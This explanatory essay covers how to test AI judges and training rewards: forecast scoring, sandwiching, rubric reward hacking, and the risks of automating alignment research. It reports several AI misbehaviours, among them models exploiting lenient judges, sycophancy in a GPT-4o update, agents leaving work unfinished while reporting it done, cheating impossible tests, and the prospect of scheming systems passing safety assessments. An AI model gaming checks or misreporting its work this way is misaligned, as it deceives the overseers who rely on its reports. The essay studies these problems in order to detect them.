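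A scored forecast is therefore evidence about the factual beliefs behind a recommendation, but not about the weight given to the residents' interests. It can discredit advice fairly quickly. For example, if a memo's recommendation depends on traffic falling by a fifth, a rise in traffic undermines it. Supporting advice takes longer, because the forecast can come true for other reasons.

Small experiments largely escape this problem because a research group can try all the options.

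### Two ways to avoid the wait

Some verdicts, such as the safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues discuss, can't wait for a result. There are two ways to get some of the evidence earlier.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed the first in 2021 and called it "sandwiching". A developer picks a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than another. For example, the model might give better medical advice than the general public but worse advice than doctors. The developer helps members of the public judge the model's answers, perhaps by giving them critiques or splitting up the questions. The doctors take no part until the end, when they grade the same answers.

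Suppose members of the public agree with the doctors on 60% of the answers without help and on 78% with it, and that two doctors agree with each other on 84%. The help has then closed

(78 − 60) / (84 − 60) = 75%

of the gap. If suitable non-experts are hard to find, the developer can create some by giving experts too little time or withholding some of the facts.

Researchers hope that help which works in sandwiching experiments will also work on tasks where the model is better than everybody. Sandwiching can't test that, because it needs experts who know better than the model. It also inherits those experts' mistakes. In 1870, a sandwiching experiment that used physicists as the experts would have rewarded judges for believing in the aether. For choosing research ideas, it isn't obvious who the experts should be, since those in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance.

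The other substitute is finished research that the judge hasn't seen. For example, the developer can take a two-year programme that ended last month, describe it to the judge as it stood at the start, ask for a verdict, and compare the verdict with what happened. The developer can do this immediately instead of waiting two years for results.

Keeping the result from the judge is hard. Wen and colleagues used only pairs in which at least one idea appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and limited its search tool to older papers. Descriptions of the ideas can also reveal the result, because people usually write them after seeing it. Mule and colleagues had people check the ideas in their test set, and the checkers found and removed some remaining statements about performance. Human judges need similar precautions. Wen and colleagues threw out three of the experts' 225 answers because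 the expert had already read about both ideas.

Unpublished results make an even safer test. Wen and colleagues also tried their system on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects in which researchers had tested new ideas from people and from an AI. It was right on 21, or 63.6%. That is encouraging, but with so few comparisons, its true accuracy could be as high as the 77% it scored on published work or no better than guessing.

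A stock of finished research also goes out of date, because each new model has been trained on more of it. The developer therefore needs a steady supply of recent or private projects.

### Keeping score

A research group that wants to know how good its own judgement is can follow a simple procedure:

1. Replace words such as "promising" with the probability of a definite event, for example "the method will find at least 70% of the planted intentions".
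2. Before starting, agree on the measurement, the threshold, the date and who will decide unclear cases.
3. Store the forecasts where nobody can edit them, and don't show them to the people who run the experiments.
4. Carry out some of the ideas that the judge rated poorly as well as those it liked.
5. Score the forecasts, and compare the score with that of a simple rule.

The usual score for such forecasts is named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If p_i is the probability given to event i, and o_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the Brier score for n forecasts is

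B = (1/n) ∑ (p_i − o_i)².

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier's original version gives numbers twice as large for yes-or-no questions, so it is worth checking which version a study uses.)

Suppose the group gives five small experiments probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two succeed. Its score is

B = (0.1² + 0.3² + 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.2²) / 5 = 0.59 / 5 = 0.118.

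In the past, 40% of the group's experiments succeeded. Someone who knew only that and forecast 0.4 every time would have scored (2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²)/5, or 0.24. The group did much better. But if the first experiment had failed too, the group would have scored 0.278, and always forecasting 0.4 would have scored 0.20. Five forecasts are enough to explain the method, but judging the group would probably take a hundred or so.

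The Brier score also rewards honesty. If someone believes an event has a 70% chance but reports p, they should expect a score of 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². This is lowest, and therefore best, when p is 0.7, so exaggerating to 0.9 makes the expected score worse.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) applied a very similar procedure to AI research agents. Six current models read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the model set a threshold and gave the probability of passing it. It then ranked its proposals in groups of five. A separate AI agent tried to run every experiment, including those ranked last, and 412 produced a result.

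The agents' forecasts beat a base rate. Kanke also compared them with forecasts from a fresh copy of the same model that was given only the paper and the descriptions of the five experiments. The agents weren't measurably more accurate than this copy, although they had been able to read the paper's code and search the literature. Their top choice was the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick would have been, but there was no evidence that it was better than whichever experiment the agent had written down first. If Kanke had used only the base rate and random picks for comparison, the agents' rankings would have looked more useful than they were. Three AI models judged the value of each experiment, so that part of the study still lacks an outside test.

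### When the later result misleads

A result that arrives on time can still measure the wrong thing. In Kanke's study, four groups of proposals included a test of whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three groups set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed. The fourth set it at 8 and failed, but all three AI reviewers read all four results as support for the idea. The Brier score would count the fourth result as a failure, which is correct for scoring the forecast, but a developer who judged the idea by that failure would reject a good idea.

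Benchmarks, citations and replications are substitutes for what the research group cares about. A judge may predict benchmark scores very well and still be unable to predict whether a line of work will make AI systems safer. The group can reduce this risk by choosing several measures that would mislead in different ways, such as a benchmark, a test by an outside team and a review after two years.

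Another problem arises when results exist only for accepted work. Suppose a funding body supports 20 of 100 proposals and 12 of those succeed, a rate of 60%. If 48 of the 80 rejected proposals would also have succeeded, their rate is 60% too, and choosing at random would have worked as well. If only eight would have succeeded, the reviewers chose much better than chance. The records of the funded projects look the same in both cases. The body can find out which is true by funding a few of the rejected proposals, chosen at random.

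Published papers have a similar gap, because researchers seldom write up ideas that failed early. A model trained on published comparisons learns to pick the better of two ideas that researchers thought worth reporting. It may be worse at recognising an idea that won't work at all.

Finally, a judge may learn to predict popularity. If the outcome is citations or acceptance by a conference, fashionable topics and famous authors will help a proposal whether or not the idea is sound. Wen and colleagues checked for a simple version of this by adding the names of well-known laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, and their system's accuracy held up. They used benchmark performance as the outcome, which fame affects less than it affects citations.

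The problem gets worse once people act on the predictions. Suppose the funding body uses an AI judge that predicts citations. The projects the judge favours receive money, attract good students and get more attention, so other researchers cite them more. The forecasts come true partly because the funding body acted on them. The judge's Brier score would improve from year to year, even if the rejected projects had better ideas.

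## Watching for systems that learn to please the judge

A judge that is good enough for occasional use can still fail in training, because training pushes the system toward work that the judge overrates. For example, a teacher who overrates confident prose will mark a few essays too high each term, which does little harm. But if a developer trains a system on many of her grades, the system will learn to write confidently whether or not it has an argument.

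### Why the selection formula stops working

The formula for choosing among drafts, gain = ρσm(N), assumes that the drafts always come from the same source and that the judge's errors follow a bell curve. Under those assumptions, choosing from more drafts always helps, though each additional draft helps less. Training breaks the first assumption because the system writes differently after each round. It then breaks the second because the new drafts contain more of whatever the judge overrated in the old ones.

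Suppose 1% of a system's essays contain invented quotations, which the judge never checks. The quotations raise an essay's score by 20 points and lower its quality by 10. Motwani and colleagues analyse an idealised form of training in which each round multiplies the probability of a draft by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the draft's reward and β is the size of the step. If β is 0.05 per point, a 20-point advantage multiplies the odds of invented quotations by e, or about 2.7, in every round. Ignoring all other differences between the essays, this gives:

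| Rounds of training | Essays with invented quotations | Change in average score | Change in average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 60% | +11.8 | −5.9 |
| 10 | 99.6% | +19.7 | −9.9 |

Motwani and colleagues also prove when training of this kind helps. If the reward is the share of comparisons that a draft wins, a small step changes average quality by about

(β/2) × gap,

where the gap is the quality gained by letting the judge choose between two of the system's current drafts. The word "current" matters, because a gap that was positive at the start can disappear. It can even turn negative, if the drafts come to differ mainly in ways that mislead the judge, and further training then makes the work worse.

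In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how selecting outputs with an imperfect judge affects their quality. They used one large reward model as the standard of quality and smaller models that imitated it as judges. For best-of-N selection, the gain in quality followed the curve d(a − bd), where d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the original ones, and a and b depend on the judge. The gain rises until d reaches a/(2b) and then falls.

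### A training judge that gives too much credit

How quickly a system goes wrong depends on the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* when they trained the same small model (7 billion parameters) with a weak judge, the cheap GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Some runs used 12,519 medical prompts and others used 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub.

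Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the model's answers to 300 test prompts. The panel's verdicts had no effect on training. The three models come from different companies, though OpenAI also made both training judges.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the rubric items for which the model had just begun to earn credit, and asked how much of that credit all three panel members would refuse:

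exploitation rate = ∑ w_k N_k J_k / ∑ w_k N_k.

Here w_k is the weight of item k. N_k is 1 if the training judge credits the item now but didn't at the last check, and J_k is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. For example, if a memo newly earns credit for items worth 6, 4 and 2 points, and the panel unanimously rejects only the first, the rate is 6/12, or 50%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The difference between the judges had looked smaller beforehand, when the weak one agreed with the panel on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, and the strong one on 92% of both. Training larger models didn't remove the problem. With the weak judge, models of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39%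 in medicine and rose by about 25 points.

Training with the weak judge improved the model at first. The panel's average score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training, the model's score similarly rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

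The 53,447 wrong credits fall into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the rubric item had several parts and the answer met only some of them, as when a policy memo forecasts the traffic but cites no source. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied, as when a memo mentions the city's buses and gets credit for explaining why its forecast should hold in that city. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in almost the same proportions.

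The panel can be wrong too. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, the panel members had macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3 (out of 100). The strong training judge scored about 80, so this comparison doesn't suggest that the panel is more accurate, and some of the answers the panel refused to credit may have deserved it. The weak judge scored lower, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so the panel's disagreements with it are stronger evidence that the judge was wrong.

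### A poor rubric that the judge applies correctly

Better judging can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. To look for this second problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 prompts from the original model and from the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel judged each pair once with the rubric and once without it.

Leaving out ties, 432 prompts had a majority winner both times. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 373 of them (86%). Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 355 (82%). (The paper's text gives 85.8% and 78.4%, which don't match its own table of verdicts.) The judges also scored the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

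| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| **Overall** | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward inclusion. Items that require something to appear in the answer, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while items about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. It made more claims and therefore more false ones, although meeting the inclusion items had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are correlations and that they didn't test whether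 a more balanced rubric would have prevented the decline.

The judges without a rubric were still instructed to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The comparison is therefore partly between two written standards, the rubric and this instruction, which penalises exactly what the rubric neglects. The instruction probably doesn't explain the whole fall in conciseness. However, no physician compared the two sets of answers, and someone who values completeness could still prefer the longer ones.

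### Changing the target during training

After their fiction model raised its score on a fixed rubric without writing better stories, Motwani and colleagues tried to make the reward harder to exploit. In their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, the model writes eight stories for a prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for a criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats.

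They also introduce the criteria gradually. Training starts with whether the story follows the prompt, and a new criterion arrives every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. At the third stage, for example, a story that beats six of the others on character, four on plot and three on following the prompt gets

½ × 6/7 + ¼ × 4/7 + ¼ × 3/7 = 0.68.

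The interval of 100 steps comes from an experiment in which models were trained on a single criterion. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

On a fiction benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, the new method's stories beat the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for training on the fixed rubric. The new method's stories kept improving past 1,000 steps and were less repetitive than the original model's. Training on the fixed rubric made stories more repetitive and sometimes added strings of stray symbols.

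In fiction, most of the benefit seems to have come from comparisons. Using them with the whole rubric at once gave 69.6%. The order of the criteria mattered little, since three random orders did as well as the planned one or better. On HealthBench, by contrast, introducing the criteria gradually gave most of the benefit even with absolute scores, perhaps because listing side effects is easier to score consistently than having a clear plot.

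The human readers' 70.5% preference for the trained model over the original is the best evidence that the stories improved, because people played no part in the training. Only GPT-5.2 compared the trained model directly with the model trained on the fixed rubric, so we don't know how large the method's advantage over the fixed-rubric model would look to people. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the new stories more often than not when it compared pairs, but when it scored stories one at a time against a benchmark's rubric, it gave the trained model 40.0 and the original 40.8.

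Relative rewards also make training harder to monitor. Stories always win half their comparisons on average, so the average reward stays at 0.5 whether the stories are getting better or worse. Developers have to measure progress in some other way.

### People as the judges

Replacing the AI judge with people doesn't remove the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were right. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems.

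Other researchers later reported bugs in the code that had made the training unrealistic. When they corrected one of the experiments, they didn't find the effect. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing, though the mechanism it describes is still plausible.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Within days it began to withdraw the update because the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated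 test results looked good, users in a trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it released the update.

The trial couldn't reveal the problem because, like the ratings, it measured whether users liked the answers. A useful check would have tested something else, such as whether the advice was sound.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems aiming to persuade outperformed champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading people to donate is different from persuading a council that a weak memo is strong, but a developer still shouldn't assume that people will notice when a system has become better at arguing than at the task.

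### Unfinished work that looks finished

A long project gives a system more ways to look successful than an essay does. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a researcher's experience working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in early 2026. In this account, the models skipped the trickier parts of large, loosely specified tasks and then reported that they had finished. Their reports often listed many completed steps, sometimes with check marks, and mentioned the gaps vaguely or not at all. If the researcher asked directly whether the model had followed all the instructions, it usually said it hadn't.

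In one case, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that its operations could run without waiting for one another and users could interrupt them. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the model described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility.

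Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but some reports misled the reviewer too. In the researcher's experience, a reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better despite accomplishing less. Reviewers caught more cheating when they were told what kind to look for.

The researcher suspects that training on tasks that are hard to check rewarded work for looking complete. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' results, but nobody outside the company can confirm it without seeing the training. The models may also have failed in some cases because they lacked the ability. The account rests mainly on one person's use of two models, which Anthropic has since replaced, on unusually hard, long, unsupervised tasks. The researcher thought it about 70% likely that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on comparable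 work, but expected something similar to persist where experts often disagree.

### Checks to run during training

Suppose a developer is using a rubric and an LLM judge to train a system to write policy memos. The checks that require the fewest resources can run throughout training, and the more demanding ones can run at intervals.

The developer should first keep some judges out of the training and have them evaluate the memos regularly. These judges should have different makers and different instructions from the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel found the weak judge's errors when it used the same rubric, but it found the rubric's omissions only when it judged without one. Even so, different models may all favor fluent prose. Held-out judges also stop being independent if the developer keeps changing the training until they approve of the memos.

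In the next check, people compare a memo from the trained system with one from an earlier version, in random order and without knowing which is which. A version trained by a simpler method is also worth including, to find out whether the new method adds anything. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a 52% preference for the trained system would be weak evidence of improvement. People in a hurry may reward the same confident tone that the training judge rewarded, so some of them should have the time and sources to check the traffic forecast.

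Tracking length and style takes little effort. A memo that has nearly tripled in length, or that now ends every paragraph with a disclaimer, is worth checking. The developer can also compare old and new memos of similar length to see whether the improvement remains. But longer answers can be better because they leave out less. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one, so length was a warning sign in both but didn't show how serious the problem was. A system may also learn a trick that these measurements don't capture.

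Giving the judge deliberately flawed answers tests it more directly. Yu and colleagues gave their judge 1,000 such answers to questions about images. It gave undeserved credit to 1.5% of the irrelevant answers, 5.6% of the wrong but plausible ones, 11.5% of those that never stated a final answer, and 18.0% of those written to exploit its weaknesses. A developer who tested only ordinary answers would have chosen a version of the judge that was easier to fool. Removing the program that checks extracted values raised accuracy on ordinary answers from 95.0% to 95.3%, but it also raised the share of exploitative answers that received credit from 18.0% to 21.2%.

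Planted flaws reveal only the weaknesses that somebody thought to test, and the model may learn to exploit others during training. The developer should therefore read some of the highest-scoring memos at each stage and add any new tricks to the test.

Finally, the developer should stop training when the independent measures stop rising, even if the training score is still going up. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect this point without an outside judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score did not indicate that training should stop.

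However, this signal shows only how well the model has learned the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept improving to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. Independent measures are noisy too, so the version that scores best may have done so partly by luck. Before releasing it, the developer should test it once more on new requests, with judges who had no part in choosing it, and be willing to return to the original model if those judges prefer it.

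## Deciding how much may rest on a verdict

Even a carefully tested judge will give some verdicts that nobody can confirm before acting on them. The council has to vote on the charge, and the research group has to pick a programme. Both need to know how likely the verdict is to be right and what will happen if it is wrong.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose accepting a piece of work brings a benefit B if the work is good and does harm H if it is bad, while rejecting it changes nothing. If p is the chance that the work is good, accepting it pays on average when

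pB > (1 − p)H, that is, when p > H / (B + H).

If the harm is as large as the benefit, p has to be above 50%. If the harm is nine times as large, p has to be above 90%, and if it is 999 times as large, above 99.9%.

Suppose half of a system's work is good, and a judge accepts 90% of the good work and 30% of the bad. Of every 100 pieces, the judge accepts 45 good ones and 15 bad ones, so the probability p that an accepted piece is good is 75%. That is high enough to act on the verdict if the harm from bad work equals the benefit from good work, but far too low if the harm is nine times larger.

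Reversibility matters first because H is small when people can undo the decision. A developer who dislikes a new model's essays can go back to the old model the same day. A city can also abolish a charge on drivers, but shops that closed because of it may not reopen.

The next consideration is how much irreversible harm a wrong verdict could do. If that harm would be very great, it may be impossible to show that the judge is right often enough. A judge that makes no mistakes in 100 tests could still have an error rate of about 3%, and it would take roughly 3,000 tests without a mistake to be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

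How much may rest on a verdict also depends on whether later use exposes mistakes. If it does so quickly, the harm stops early and people learn how far to trust the judge. This helps little if the first mistake is a disaster.

Finally, agreement between judges is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. If a second judge has the same error rates as the first, makes its errors independently and also accepts the work, p rises from 75% to 90%. A third such judge raises it to 96%. If the second and third judges are copies of the first, p stays at 75%.

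| | Essay on the printing press | Choice of research direction | Memo on charging drivers | Advice on the job abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can people undo the decision?** | Yes: the teacher can change the mark | Partly: the group can switch programmes but can't recover the time | Partly: the council can drop the charge, but some effects will last | Partly: the person can come home but can't get back time with the parent |
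| **What does a mistake cost?** | Usually one unfair mark | Up to two years of work | Money, trade and health across a city | A great deal to one family |
| **Will later use expose it?** | Only if somebody rereads the essay | Partly: the group sees its own results but not the other programme's | Partly: traffic counts can reveal a bad forecast | The person may notice, but the developer may never hear |
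| **Are there independent judges?** | Yes: other teachers | Some: specialists often share assumptions | Yes: including residents with different interests | Few: hardly anyone else knows the family |

A single LLM judge is good enough to choose which of ten draft essays a student reads first. If the essay decides a university place, a mistake does more harm and is harder to undo, so the school should have a second marker and allow appeals.

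The research group can commit to six months at first instead of two years. A favourable verdict on the memo is enough reason for the council to discuss the charge. Before voting for it, the council should pay for a separate traffic forecast, and it could introduce the charge for a trial period first.

The chatbot can offer its advice on fairly weak grounds if it tells the person which visa rules to check and leaves the decision to them. A developer who trains the chatbot on verdicts about such advice needs stronger grounds, because many families will get the same advice.

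### When AI does the alignment research

All four considerations count against relying on a verdict when AI systems do the research meant to make their successors safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue in five steps that this could end in catastrophe even if none of the systems is trying to sabotage the work.

1. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation isn't "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
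2. Nobody can measure this directly, so the assessment depends on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Somebody has to judge what each experiment reveals about the new system, and then combine many experiments into one estimate.
3. Some of these judgements will be wrong, and the errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
4. Waiting for later work to expose the errors is unsafe, because a developer may already have released a dangerous system by then.
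5. The agents therefore have to do these tasks reliably the first time, and training them on human approval won't achieve that, because people approve of some wrong answers.

Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that the research fails to find a way to align the next system. That would be bad, but people would at least know they had failed.

Suppose a set of papers contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Eight obvious errors and 18 subtle ones remain, so the share of errors that are subtle rises from 20% to 69%. Training the agents on the reviewers' verdicts would raise it further, because they would learn to avoid only the errors that reviewers catch.

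Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find. Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, and a reviewer might not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to review properly, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. If agents invent their own measures of safety, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study that uses it.

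The evidence for the third step is still indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But the developers noticed these failures, so the figures show that models present bad work as good, not that reviewers fail to spot it. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as the tasks get harder.

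A developer could make the fourth step less dangerous by releasing a new system gradually, starting where it can do little harm, which would expose some mistakes safely. However, good behaviour in those settings is limited evidence of how the system would behave with more power, and someone would have to judge how strong that evidence is.

### More hopeful views

Leike is more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved*. He concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending a good part of the year on them. But he thinks researchers can now measure progress in many areas of alignment. For example, they can measure how much a method narrows the gap between a weak supervisor and a strong one. They can also have one AI agent try to provoke bad behaviour from a model and have another model score the result. By this last measure, which he calls very imperfect,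 Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025.

He also thinks people need to build a system that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, which is an easier problem than aligning a superintelligence. Since it would work at a human level in their own field, they could still read and understand what it did. It could then work on aligning a superintelligence.

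If the system had poor judgement about which ideas to pursue, Leike would let it try many and filter the results, and have it replicate the most interesting ones many times. He adds that such judgements take up only a small part of researchers' time today. They still matter, since a decision made in an afternoon can determine what a team does for a year.

A reply posted under *Alignment is not solved* raises three objections. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or of a few closely related ones, may all make the same mistake. Every part of research also involves fuzzy judgements, even organising the code and choosing which results to plot, so nobody can isolate them for checking. And as models go beyond what people have done, there will be less human work to learn good judgement from, so training will depend more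 on people's preferences.

The first objection is the strongest, and it applies directly to replication. Having the same model repeat an experiment twenty times can show that the result wasn't luck, but all twenty runs may rest on the same false assumption. The second objection is less worrying, because most choices about code and plots hardly affect the conclusion. Developers can respond to the third by collecting more verdicts from human researchers while the work is still at a human level, but this would not help much once the work goes beyond that level.

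In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people can evaluate it. He is most optimistic about work that people can check with experiments or formal methods such as proofs. He thinks AI systems could do a huge amount of this work, and that people could use the results to help automate the rest safely. The rest, which he calls "conceptual alignment research", depends more on argument. He thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely.

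Carlsmith thinks people should try hard to automate alignment research even though it could fail in many ways. If AI greatly speeds up work on more capable systems while safety still depends on a few slow human researchers, safety will fall behind. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he allows that alignment may need only a little human work, but he doesn't want to count on it.

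In a discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one critic objects that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual work. The critic had looked up how long certain brain chemicals take to be reabsorbed and found very different figures, which somebody has to think through to reconcile. If the critic is right, experiments alone can check less of alignment research than it seems. Carlsmith grants in the same discussion that research on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, and says this is one reason to restrain capability development.

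Others hope that a model trained on a wide enough range of checkable tasks, such as mathematics and programming, will also become good at fuzzy tasks that nobody can score. Bowkis and colleagues trace this suggestion to a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Supporters can point out that models already write well, although writing has no answer key.

Bowkis and colleagues answer that people judge ordinary writing fairly well, so models could have learned it directly from human feedback. The quality of models' writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks that people judge badly. They also raise a more basic problem. Suppose a model learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and its developer hopes it can now design a better one. The developer can't confirm this without a way to recognise a better test, which was missing in the first place. The skill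 may well carry over, but nobody can tell how far without a separate way to evaluate the harder task.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Combining evidence would still be a problem even if each study were sound individually. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find a new system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. We can use some numbers to work out how much the shared theory matters.

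Suppose each study has a 0.8 chance of favouring safety if the system is safe and a 0.4 chance if it is unsafe. A favourable study is then twice as likely if the system is safe. Someone who starts with even odds and treats the ten studies as independent will multiply the odds by 2 ten times, which gives 1,024 to 1. The chance that the system is unsafe is

1 / (1 + 1,024) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, whether or not the system is safe. If it is false, the studies can't tell the difference, and each favours safety with probability 0.8 either way. The chance of ten favourable results is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, for a safe system. For an unsafe one it is

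0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0108.

The chance that the system is unsafe is therefore 0.0108 / (0.107 + 0.0108), or about 9%. That is more than 90 times the first answer, although the studies and their results are the same.

| Favourable studies | Chance the system is unsafe if the studies are independent | Chance if they share a theory that may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
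| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

After the first ten studies, more of the same kind are almost useless. Even a million couldn't bring the chance that the system is unsafe below 1/11, or 9.1%, because an unsafe system would pass them all as easily as a safe one if the theory were false. A single favourable study of the same strength that doesn't depend on the theory would lower the chance from 9.2% to 4.8%. Testing the theory could help even more. If the tests reduced the chance that the theory is false from 10% to 1%, the original ten studies would leave only a 1.1% chance that the system is unsafe.

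The calculation is easy because we know what the studies share. In practice, they may share an unnoticed assumption, or the agents that ran them may have the same blind spot from training. Bowkis and colleagues add that the pattern can change suddenly. For instance, if a new system learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

One response is to have an agent select the few most important papers, so that people have fewer connections to work out. But then people must rely on the agent's selection. Safety engineers in other fields draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues think this may help. Such a network can include only known dependencies.

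### Two tests of AI researchers in 2026

Two studies from August 2026 seem to disagree about how well AI agents do research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers that humans had submitted to NeurIPS. One paper was about the personas language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and computing time for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

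Both reviewers rejected the papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of experiments, and the reviewers found their first hypotheses reasonable. But the agents dropped the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. One agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could exist. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

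The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging such research than at producing it, but they can't be sure, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

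Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approaches, and were co-authors of the study. The study's leading members disclose that some of them already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit. Still, the scores weren't borderline, and an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failings when it repeated one of the projects.

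Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, got much better results. Their agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, ran each for about half an hour, and saw the trained model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark got zero however well it did on the others. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

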